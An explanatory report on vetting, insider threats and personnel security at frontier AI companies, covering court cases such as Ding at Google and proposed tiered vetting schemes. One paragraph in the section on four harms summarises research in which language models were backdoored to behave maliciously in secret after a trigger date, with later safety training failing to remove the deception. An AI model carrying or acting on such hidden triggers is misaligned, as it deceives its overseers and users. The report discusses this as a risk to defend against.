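# Securing the AI workforce: how governments vet, trust and keep the people who build frontier AI

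## What people inside an AI company can take, leak or damage

Personnel security is the part of an organisation's security that deals with its own people. It covers checks before hiring, rules and monitoring during employment, and arrangements when someone leaves. Governments have long required it in defence and intelligence work, and officials and researchers now want to extend it to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general AI models. These are private businesses, and most of their work is unclassified. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, by a former OpenAI board member who is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes frontier AI as an especially strategic part of a larger industry because these companies are trying to build systems as capable as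 human experts.

### What the companies hold

The most compact valuable thing an insider can steal is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Training a frontier model takes vast computing power, but running it takes far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. A thief can also train the copy further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and the company cannot prevent this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists, puts the commercial value of weights at potentially billions of dollars. It warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

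Stolen weights become less useful as newer models appear, but algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models, help a rival build its own next model. They matter more to a country short of chips, because a method that halves the computing needed for a training run helps most when computing is scarce. Feith's written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei may produce only one or two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Algorithmic secrets also leak more easily than weights. Weights are a very large file on a known set of servers, which engineers can encrypt and monitor, while a training method may fit on a page of notes or into a conversation.

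Companies also hold unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success, cites expert estimates that put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI. The exact figure will have changed since then, but when a lead is measured in months, stealing one unreleased model could erase much of it.

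A model's outputs can be as sensitive as the model itself. In December 2026 AI companies warned organisations to upgrade their encryption because AI-driven discoveries had begun to threaten it. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) relays a report that these warnings alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and code-making agency, which feared that China could steal the discoveries and use them to break encryption.

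Some knowledge is never written down. An engineer who has spent years on training runs knows which promising ideas failed and which odd-looking fix mattered, and keeps that knowledge after leaving the company. Feith contrasts AI companies with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worked behind fences in the New Mexico desert, though Soviet spies still got in. AI researchers travel, publish, change jobs and work alongside contractors and cloud providers. Feith acknowledges that this openness helps drive American innovation but says it also gives attackers many more possible ways in.

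### Four harms

Theft is the copying of weights, code or methods for the benefit of someone else, usually a competitor or a foreign state. It lets the recipient close a technological gap without paying for the research or waiting for it. Jones, in *25 Years After 9/11*, similarly describes Chinese hacking of Western companies and universities as a way to skip the slow research and development phases of a new technology.

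Leaking is disclosing material without permission, whether to a journalist, a friend or the public. A thief normally wants the material to stay secret from everyone but the buyer, whereas a leak can reach every rival at once. Some leakers want attention, while others believe the public ought to know about a danger. A programme that treats every disclosure as an attack will therefore also silence people with something important to report.

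Sabotage covers anything that makes a company's systems fail or misbehave. An insider might delete data, corrupt a training run or switch off monitoring. A risk peculiar to AI is that someone with access to training could alter the model's conduct by disabling its safeguards or planting behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on applying the lessons of personnel security to AI, describes experiments in which researchers trained language models to act maliciously in secret, for example from a certain date onwards. Later safety training failed to remove all of the deception. The researchers had full control of their models and no colleagues reviewing the changes, so the experiments don't show how easily an employee could do the same inside a company, but they do suggest that a company might struggle to undo the damage. Martin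 and Mercer also point out that many technology companies leave fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's conduct, to poorly paid gig workers whose values the companies know little about.

An expert's move to a rival is a different kind of loss because it need not involve wrongdoing. A researcher who resigns and joins a laboratory in another country can take years of experience there without taking any files or breaking a contract. Vetting cannot prevent such moves, which depend on pay, working conditions, immigration rules and the researcher's own loyalties.

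Feith lists insiders as one of three threats to AI companies. The other two, hacking and industrial-scale distillation, would remain even if every employee were loyal. In distillation, outsiders put huge numbers of questions to a public model and train their own model on the answers. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese, of doing this through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

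### Four kinds of insider

An insider, in the broad sense, is anyone, including a contractor, who has authorised access and could misuse it. Martin and Mercer use the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They identify several traits on which such people differed in past cases. Three of these traits (intention, outside influence and timing) are enough to separate the kinds of insider that matter most for an AI company.

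| Kind of insider | Intends the act? | Who directs it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent placed at hiring | Yes | A foreign state or other outside group | Before joining |
| Employee recruited or coerced later | Yes, though perhaps under duress | A foreign state or other outside group | After joining |
| Employee acting for personal gain | Yes | The employee alone | Usually after joining |
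| Careless employee | No | Nobody, though an outsider may exploit the lapse | After joining |

Checks at hiring work best against planted agents, who have a false identity or a hidden tie that an investigator can find. Gekker and colleagues note that North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at American companies. But Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Known cases may undercount planted agents, since well-trained ones are the least likely to be caught. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to spend a vetting programme's whole effort on job applicants. Someone who passes every check at 25 may have gambling debts at 32, or a parent abroad whom a foreign security service has started to visit.

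Martin and Mercer judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, could do the most harm. The state adds money, patience and technical help to the employee's access and knowledge of where things are. Insiders also tend to gather more access than their jobs gave them, so the risk may be greater than a person's formal role suggests.

Greed and espionage are often hard to tell apart, as with the former Google engineer who took AI secrets while secretly building a business in China. The difference still matters for prevention, because an employee who plans a start-up has no foreign handler for a counterintelligence service to detect. Carelessness needs different remedies. An investigation into the finances of an engineer who copies code to a personal account to work over the weekend would find nothing, and that engineer needs training and better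 tools.

### Checking people and securing computers

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct to decide what access to allow. Adjudication is the step where someone weighs the findings and makes that decision. If an investigator finds a large debt and a brother in Shanghai, for example, the adjudicator has to judge whether either matters for this person in this job. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may receive classified information. Since most of what AI companies hold is unclassified, an employee can work on the world's most valuable model without a clearance, after a commercial check that typically covers criminal records and past jobs.

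Computer security limits what each account can open, encrypts files and raises an alarm when data moves unusually. It is much less useful when someone authorized to open a file does so for the wrong reason. Vetting deals with the person behind the account. Martin and Mercer describe its aim as ensuring that people with access are trustworthy and stay that way. They divide trustworthiness into good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Records can help assess some of these qualities, but they reveal little about intentions, which can also change.

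Vetting and technical security cannot replace each other. Encryption cannot stop an engineer from remembering a method, and giving a thousand people access to the weights is unwise even if they all have clean records. One of the most useful measures is to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems, which leaves fewer people to vet and fewer accounts to watch. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which Gekker and colleagues cite, urged companies to do this.

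Vetting is also the less proven of the two. Martin and Mercer, who favour personnel security, call it immature compared with cyber security and concede that the evidence for many of its practices is limited. The specialists behind Gekker and colleagues' agenda ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the ten most important priorities. Their top priority was a national policy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. These rankings are the opinions of a small group, and several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, though not vetting.

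### A risk to screen and an asset to keep

A government can see the same researcher both as a possible leak and as one of the few people who can do the work. Counterintelligence officers, whose job is to stop foreign spies, tend to investigate, restrict and monitor the researcher, while officials concerned with national competitiveness tend to offer money, visas and freedom.

The United States took both views in its policy on quantum technology, another field in which it fears Chinese espionage. According to *Ushering in the New Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), the House Republican Policy Committee's summary of a June 2026 executive order, President Trump expanded an FBI-led counterintelligence team to protect quantum institutions and firms, and told agencies to explore special pay scales and retention bonuses for quantum experts.

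Tight security can make it harder to recruit people and do research. Long investigations slow down hiring, and a candidate with other offers may not wait. Strict limits on who may see what keep colleagues from helping each other. Gekker and colleagues, who want more vetting, warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, create single points of failure and make a company less attractive to the best people. A specialist whom an American company turns away still has the expertise, and a rival state may want it, so a check meant to prevent the loss of knowledge can cause it. Conversely, a company that hires fast, recruits worldwide and lets its staff talk freely will attract talent but also give a foreign intelligence service more openings. The size of these effects in AI would have to be measured, and Gekker and colleagues base their warning on judgement rather than measurements.

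### AI companies as intelligence targets

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a public hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks, as part of a year-long bipartisan review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations (House Intelligence Committee, *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that AI companies came up repeatedly. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that government secrets would always attract spies, but that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today is "looking at frontier model companies". He urged the committee to rethink counterintelligence because the government alone no longer "holds the keys".

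H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, blamed the weak response on the shift to counterterrorism after 2001, which he said drew resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the range of targets had widened to include private companies in particular. He also expected AI to help detect human spies through kinds of analysis that people cannot do.

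Agreement between officials from both parties carries some weight, but all of them had left government, and they were describing priorities rather than counting operations. The fourth witness, Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, did not share their emphasis. He listed companies among China's targets in his written testimony but did not single out AI firms, and he gave much more space to missiles, drones and attacks on infrastructure.

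The NSA gave stronger confirmation on 8 December 2026, when it said in a statement that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the companies on their defence. The agency gave no examples, and it had a reason to stress the threat, since press reports had just accused it of holding back AI research on cryptography.

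In June, a White House memorandum told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). But at the time of the July hearing, AI had no dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research, Defense One reported. For quantum firms, the FBI had the Quantum Information Science and Technology Counterintelligence Protection Team, which the president ordered the bureau to expand, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Twin Executive Orders Seek to Spur Quantum Leap in Technology and Cybersecurity*.

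That gap appears to have remained open in early December. Feith, who testified to the same committee after the July hearing, was still calling for a lasting security compact. The government would supply threat intelligence and help with vetting, and the companies would meet serious standards for access and monitoring. On 30 November Feldman, Xiao and Dagher urged Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026), to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility. The NSA's statement of 8 December describes collaboration but names no new body or programme. Reuters reported that the agency was considering a rule for one field, which would require government clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The companies have meanwhile been hiring their own counterintelligence staff.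 Anthropic had made 33 such hires by mid-November 2026, against nine in all of 2024 (Ma, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, 2026).

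## What the known cases show

Officials who warn about spies in AI companies have published few examples, so most public knowledge of insiders comes from court files. The files cover a handful of people, and much of their content is one side's accusations. Of the cases below from large AI companies, only one has gone to trial, and the judge later overturned half the verdict.

### Linwei Ding at Google

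Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He wrote software for the data centres where Google trains large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines and the programs that coordinate them. Google restricted these documents to employees whose work concerned them.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), from 21 May 2022 he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google had a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads continued until spring 2023. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical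 of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own Shanghai company, Zhisuan, to build software for AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. In November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing and circulated a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

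Google caught Ding through a later and smaller upload, which he made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned of the Beijing pitch, cut off his network access and searched his past activity. It did not find the uploads of 2022 and 2023 until this search, more than 19 months after the first of them. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

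Google's logs already held the evidence, and the company could have searched them on 8 December. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the trial evidence, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did it after signing the statement. Cutting off his work account on 8 December would not have prevented the download, because the files were already in his personal account. But a full search that day would have shown Google that there were files to recover.

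In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Each theft count was paired with an espionage count covering the same category of documents, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence of that intent was too weak, and let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He had explained at an earlier hearing that Ding finished the uploads in spring 2023, whereas the evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn. Accounts written before August, including testimony to Congress, describe Ding as guilty on fourteen counts.

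Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department has appealed the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme that had funded it, and three linked entities. China's commerce ministry called the move egregious and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

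### xAI and Xuechen Li

No court has decided whether Xuechen Li stole anything from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Li joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to train its model, Grok, with access to the company's whole technical system. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he sold about $7 million of xAI shares in the summer of 2025, with the company's help, and received the last of the money on 25 July. It alleges that on the same day he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to his own storage, and deleted his browser history and system logs. According to the complaint, he resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

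Routine security reviews revealed the alleged copying after Li had left, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. By 14 August, 20 days after the alleged copying, xAI's lawyers were meeting Li and a criminal defence lawyer. xAI alleges that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten document at these meetings. That would be strong evidence, but the public knows of it through xAI's own pleading, and Li has denied wrongdoing. Early in September 2025 a judge issued a temporary restraining order. Li's lawyer did not oppose the order being issued, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself because there was also a criminal investigation, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports. The civil suit was still open in June 2026.

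In a second lawsuit, xAI accused OpenAI of acquiring secrets by hiring away its staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed an early version in February 2026 because xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. In June she dismissed the amended version permanently. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so, and said that employers routinely ask candidates about past work. OpenAI says Li never worked there. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li copied the files.

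Li doesn't fit the usual profile of a risky employee, because investigators look for debt and he had just become rich. xAI had run background checks on staff with access to its data, trained them in security and made them sign confidentiality agreements. On his last day, Li also signed a form certifying that he had returned or deleted everything, much as Ding had done at Google. If xAI's allegations are true, both men still had the files when they signed.

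### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The arrest and plea don't establish what the device captured, whether the engineer put it there or who was meant to hear the recordings.

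Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, saw the case as a reason to tighten controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Controls on files would do little against a microphone, because people in a meeting room may discuss a training method, an unreleased model or a security weakness without opening a document, and no log records what they said. The relevant defences are physical, namely searches for devices and limits on who may enter which rooms.

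### Applicants under false identities

Ding and Li applied for their jobs under their own names, but some North Korean remote workers use stolen identities. They depend on accomplices in the United States, who keep the company laptops at home so the workers appear to log in from within the country. The usual aim is to earn salaries for the North Korean state, though company accounts also let the workers steal data or plant malware.

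KnowBe4, a security training firm, described hiring a software engineer for an internal AI team in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024). The applicant completed four video interviews and passed a background check using a real American's stolen identity. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security software detected this, and its staff isolated the machine in about 25 minutes, before the worker reached any company data.

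Other employers took longer to notice. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a scheme that had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. Prosecutors alleged that, over more than two months in early 2024, one worker abroad had opened files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, including export-controlled technical data.

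In the filing for its share listing, Anthropic warns investors about job applicants with false identities. This is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs, since companies list risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. KnowBe4's account is more informative because it identifies the check that failed. The firm had confirmed that the identity was real and had a clean record, but not that it belonged to the person on the screen.

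### Which controls worked

| Case | Kind of insider | Could a check at hiring have caught it? | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google (theft proved, appeal pending) | Employee acting for personal gain | Unlikely. The uploads began three years after he joined | An upload alert and a search of old logs did, late. Earlier log reviews could have |
| Li at xAI (alleged, he denies wrongdoing) | Employee acting for personal gain, if the allegations are true | Unlikely. The alleged copying came 17 months after he joined | A security review did, after he left. Blocking transfers to outside storage could have |
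| Engineer at OpenAI (alleged, pleaded not guilty) | Not established | Not known | Room restrictions and searches for devices could have |
| North Korean worker at KnowBe4 | Agent placed at hiring | Yes, if someone had matched the person to the identity | A malware alarm did, within minutes |

The table makes checks at hiring look worse than they are because it includes only people who were hired. When a company turns away an impostor or a thief at the application stage, there is no court case to record. A fair test would compare the people whom checks rejected with those they let through, but companies do not publish such figures.

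The table contains no clear example of an outside power recruiting an employee after they were hired, the kind of insider Martin and Mercer consider most dangerous, but there is one from an older industry. In 2011 Sinovel, a state-backed Chinese wind-turbine maker, recruited an employee of its American supplier AMSC to hand over the source code that controlled the turbines. Sinovel then stopped accepting and paying for shipments. AMSC lost more than a billion dollars in market value and shrank from over 900 employees to under 300, according to a former CIA officer's statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Lyons 2026, *Written Testimony*). American prosecutors won a conviction, and Sinovel paid a fine of $59 million. Few AI companies depend on a Chinese customer as AMSC did, but approaching one employee with the right access would work just as well against them.

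### How far the cases can be trusted as a sample

A theft becomes public only if the company notices it and then either sues or reports it to authorities who agree to prosecute. Each step filters out some thefts, so the known cases are unlikely to be typical.

Clumsy thieves are easier to catch, so the known cases probably understate the skill of the people who steal AI secrets, though nobody can tell from them by how much. Ding uploaded files from China to an account in his own name and presented himself as a chief executive at a public event. The judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Google took more than a year and a half to find it. Somebody who photographed a screen or memorised a method would have left far less evidence.

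Companies may detect most of the thefts that never lead to a prosecution. Lyons, who co-founded the 2430 Group to help companies and universities resist economic espionage, testified that the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty cases a year under the Economic Espionage Act, against thousands of incidents. He gave several reasons why a company that discovers a theft might keep quiet. It must investigate at its own expense and then cooperate with a prosecution that can last years, while any fines go to the Treasury. If it does business in China, it risks losing access to the market or running into trouble with regulators and suppliers. A listed company also has to worry about its share price and questions about its management. Suing for damages is little help, because a Chinese firm without American assets can ignore the judgment.

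Accounting rules also let companies stay silent about theft. American companies must disclose a loss when it is probable and they can estimate its size. They usually can't estimate the loss from a stolen design, because it depends on what the design will be worth to a competitor. Lyons concludes that such losses almost never appear in financial statements. He proposes giving companies that report state-sponsored theft a share of the fines and 12 to 18 months of confidentiality for the investigation, and paying bounties to individuals who come forward. Such payments would bring more cases to light, but they would also reward companies for blaming a foreign state when an ordinary competitor was at fault.

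The reasons he gives for silence are plausible, and they apply fairly strongly to AI companies that depend on investors' confidence. His figures are less reliable, because he gave no source for the "thousands of incidents" and did not define an incident. His organisation exists to fight this threat, and he chose his case studies to persuade senators. In one of them, hackers penetrated the telecoms company Nortel for a decade without any insider being involved. Prosecutions are easier to check than thefts, but even a correct ratio between the two would not show how many thefts took place at AI companies.

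Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial. If investigators look hardest at people with ties to China, those people will appear most often in court records whether or not they steal more than others do. The Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022 raised the same concern. A security chief who used these cases to profile the typical thief would partly be copying the investigators' assumptions.

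Nobody outside the frontier AI companies knows how many of their thousands of employees have taken material, how many companies found out, or how many staff share a trait such as having a relative in China. Without those numbers, the cases can show how a theft happens and where a control failed, but not how likely a particular employee is to steal or whether an extra check would reduce that risk.

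### Commercial theft or state espionage

On one reading, most of the known cases are about money. Ding wanted to run a company and raise capital for it. Li, if xAI is right, was leaving for a nearby competitor. In neither case has anyone proved that a foreign intelligence service gave instructions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* sums up the August ruling: "the government proved a theft and did not prove a state." On this reading, a company facing such thieves needs good logs, firm rules on outside work and careful exit procedures, which it can manage without the intelligence services.

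The ruling was narrower than that reading suggests. It depended on whether Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files, and on what prosecutors had argued to the jury. Someone who steals for private reasons can still deliver the result to a state. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also cited a Zhisuan memo with plans to sell services to government agencies and universities.

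Lyons argues that China's system works this way. The state sets technological goals and, through its talent programmes, offers signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, along with housing, laboratories and shares. Individuals then have an incentive to bring technology home, without any official having to order a particular theft. Lyons found it striking that Ding advertised Google's designs to investors as his company's advantage, as if the theft were a credential. The argument explains Ding's conduct well, but it is hard to disprove, since almost any theft by someone who later does business in China would fit it. It also does not cover an engineer who leaves for an American rival.

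Criminal convictions are a poor measure of how much espionage there is, because the espionage charge is hard to sustain even against a state-owned defendant. The FBI had called Ding's verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but it lasted less than seven months. In July 2026 the Justice Department also dropped a 15-year-old prosecution of Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and cannot bring the charges again, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports. Intelligence agencies may also hold evidence that they would never reveal in open court, which could explain why the NSA speaks of active targeting while the public files contain so little evidence of it.

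## Deciding which jobs need vetting

A company can't predict from the known cases which employee will steal, but it can work out how much harm the holder of each job could do. A vetting programme therefore starts by grading each job by the worst damage that a dishonest, coerced or careless holder could cause, before anyone looks at candidates. The grade determines how closely an investigator examines whoever takes the job.

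Whether a job needs vetting depends on the access it gives, and a person's background matters only later, at the adjudication stage. Two engineers might have grown up in the same foreign city and have the same debts, but one maintains the company's public website and the other runs the servers that hold an unreleased model. A programme that graded people by background would treat them alike, although only the second engineer could give a rival the model.

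A post's grade should depend on what the person in it can copy, alter or switch off. Title and seniority are poor guides, since a technician who replaces disks in a data centre may be able to do more harm than the head of marketing. Gekker and colleagues recommend that a person's clearance level match or exceed the sensitivity of whatever they can reach, so a single powerful permission is enough to raise a post's grade. Because insiders tend to collect access beyond their formal role, the company has to grade the permissions people actually hold, not the ones in their job descriptions.

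### How the US government grades posts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) together set federal vetting policy. Their *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* require every executive-branch agency to grade each of its positions and record the grade. The rule covers civilian staff, military personnel and contractors. All agencies use the same method, the Position Designation System.

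An official using the system starts with the duties of the post and judges how badly misconduct by its holder could damage the "efficiency or integrity of the service", which sets the post's risk level. The official then judges whether the holder could materially harm national security, and how severely, which sets its sensitivity level. Together the two levels determine how deep the investigation goes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this description from the US standards agency NIST as the starting point for grading jobs at AI companies.

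A post can be sensitive even if its holder never sees a classified document. According to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a government summary of the vetting system, national security vetting applies to positions that could materially affect national security "with or without access to classified information". The federal system covers only people who work for the government or on its behalf, so it leaves out most staff of AI companies. But it is a useful precedent for an industry whose most valuable material is unclassified, because officials can grade a post by the damage its holder could do, without having to classify anything first.

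Grades also go out of date. Under federal rules, a move to a more sensitive post is an "upgrade" that needs further vetting. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to review every grade once a year, and sooner if a job's duties or access change significantly.

### Three levels or five

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed a three-level scheme in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* for AI companies that employ foreign nationals under export-control law. A company could use the same levels to grade all its posts.

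Most staff would go through only status and list checks. These establish whether a person counts as foreign under export law and whether they are on a government list of restricted parties.

The middle level is for people who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These jobs are sensitive because a model can generate dangerous information on request, including information that nobody at the company stored in a file. A log of opened files would not capture this, so Khawam and Schnabel want companies to record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. People at this level would undergo a review of their foreign contacts, covering regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.

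The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the deepest scrutiny. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and adjudicators would judge them by guidelines adapted from those for security clearances.

Thiergart and colleagues use five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. Their draft standard, dated March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from frontier AI companies. It is written for Security Level 5 (SL5), a term that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* for protection that could plausibly defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft describes a goal rather than current practice.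 A companion document defines the sensitivity levels in full, but the draft gives the main requirements.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure packet, with a new screening every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure packet | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
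| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet | Heavier than SenL-2 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure packet, plus verified interviews with the person and with referees | Heavier than SenL-3 | Also notice of travel and acceptance of two-person approval for critical actions |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with a new screening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

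The two proposals differ most on the least sensitive jobs. Every employee, including a receptionist, would complete the SL5 disclosure packet, which is modelled on the SF-86, the long form that the US government uses for national security posts. Under the Just Security scheme, a receptionist would need only the status and list checks.

Which of these is reasonable depends on the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues assume an opponent with the equivalent of a thousand skilled people, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. That opponent could start with any employee and work inwards, which is some reason to examine everyone. A company that mainly fears thieves like those in the court files would learn little from its receptionist's life history, and it would have to store thousands of such histories safely. Five levels let a company add a duty, such as reporting foreign contacts, without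 also paying for interviews, but three are easier to apply consistently. Neither proposal includes results from a company that has tried it.

### Cutting access before vetting people

A company should first ask how many of its most sensitive posts it needs, and then vet the people in them. RAND made this argument in 2024, after interviewing about 30 specialists in AI, security and insider threats. It defined five security levels and said that reducing the number of people with authorised access to a model's weights was a critical part of reaching the third, the first level meant to stop insiders.

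Cutting access also protects against outsiders. A hacker who takes over an employee's laptop or password can reach whatever that employee could, and vetting doesn't help because the employee is honest. Cutting access before vetting also saves money, since a company that vets first will pay for deep investigations of people who turn out not to need the access.

Some of the specialists insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company drastically cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. To ease the conflict, RAND proposed restricting how people use the weights. A researcher would send a request to software that runs the model and returns the result without giving the researcher a copy of the weights. RAND judged that most uses of the weights don't require being able to read all of them.

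Some work is harder to do through such an interface. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need programs that read the weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues propose running these programs inside an isolated enclave, where nobody can write code interactively and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. A researcher used to trying twenty small changes in an afternoon would find this very slow.

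Public documents reveal little about how far companies have cut access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with Californian and EU rules, states that only authorised personnel can use the interfaces to unreleased models and that the company regularly reviews their access. Controls on the weights include approval by several people and detailed logs. The framework does not give the number of people with access or grade posts, so an outsider can't tell whether 30 people or 1,000 have access, or whether the number is falling. In an undated talk, *Security*, the SL5 standard's lead author estimated that most frontier companies were finishing RAND's second level and moving into the third, but said that none of this was publicly stated.

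An invented company with 4,000 staff shows how much depends on that number. It uses the three-level scheme:

- **Basic level:** 3,400 people, including sales, legal and most product staff.
- **Middle level:** 500 people, of whom 400 are researchers who query unreleased models and 100 run weapons-related and cyber tests.
- **Top level:** 100 people, of whom 30 can move the weights and 70 can disable safeguards.

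Suppose a basic check takes one hour of work, a middle-level check ten hours and a top-level check 60. Vetting the whole company then takes 14,400 hours. If the 400 researchers can still copy the weights, they need top-level checks, and the total more than doubles.

| Arrangement | Basic | Middle | Top | Hours of vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers use a restricted interface | 3,400 | 500 | 100 | 14,400 |
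| Researchers can copy the weights | 3,400 | 100 | 500 | 34,400 |
| Managers grade every post at the top | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 240,000 |

The company and the hours are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a deep check takes many times as long as a light one.

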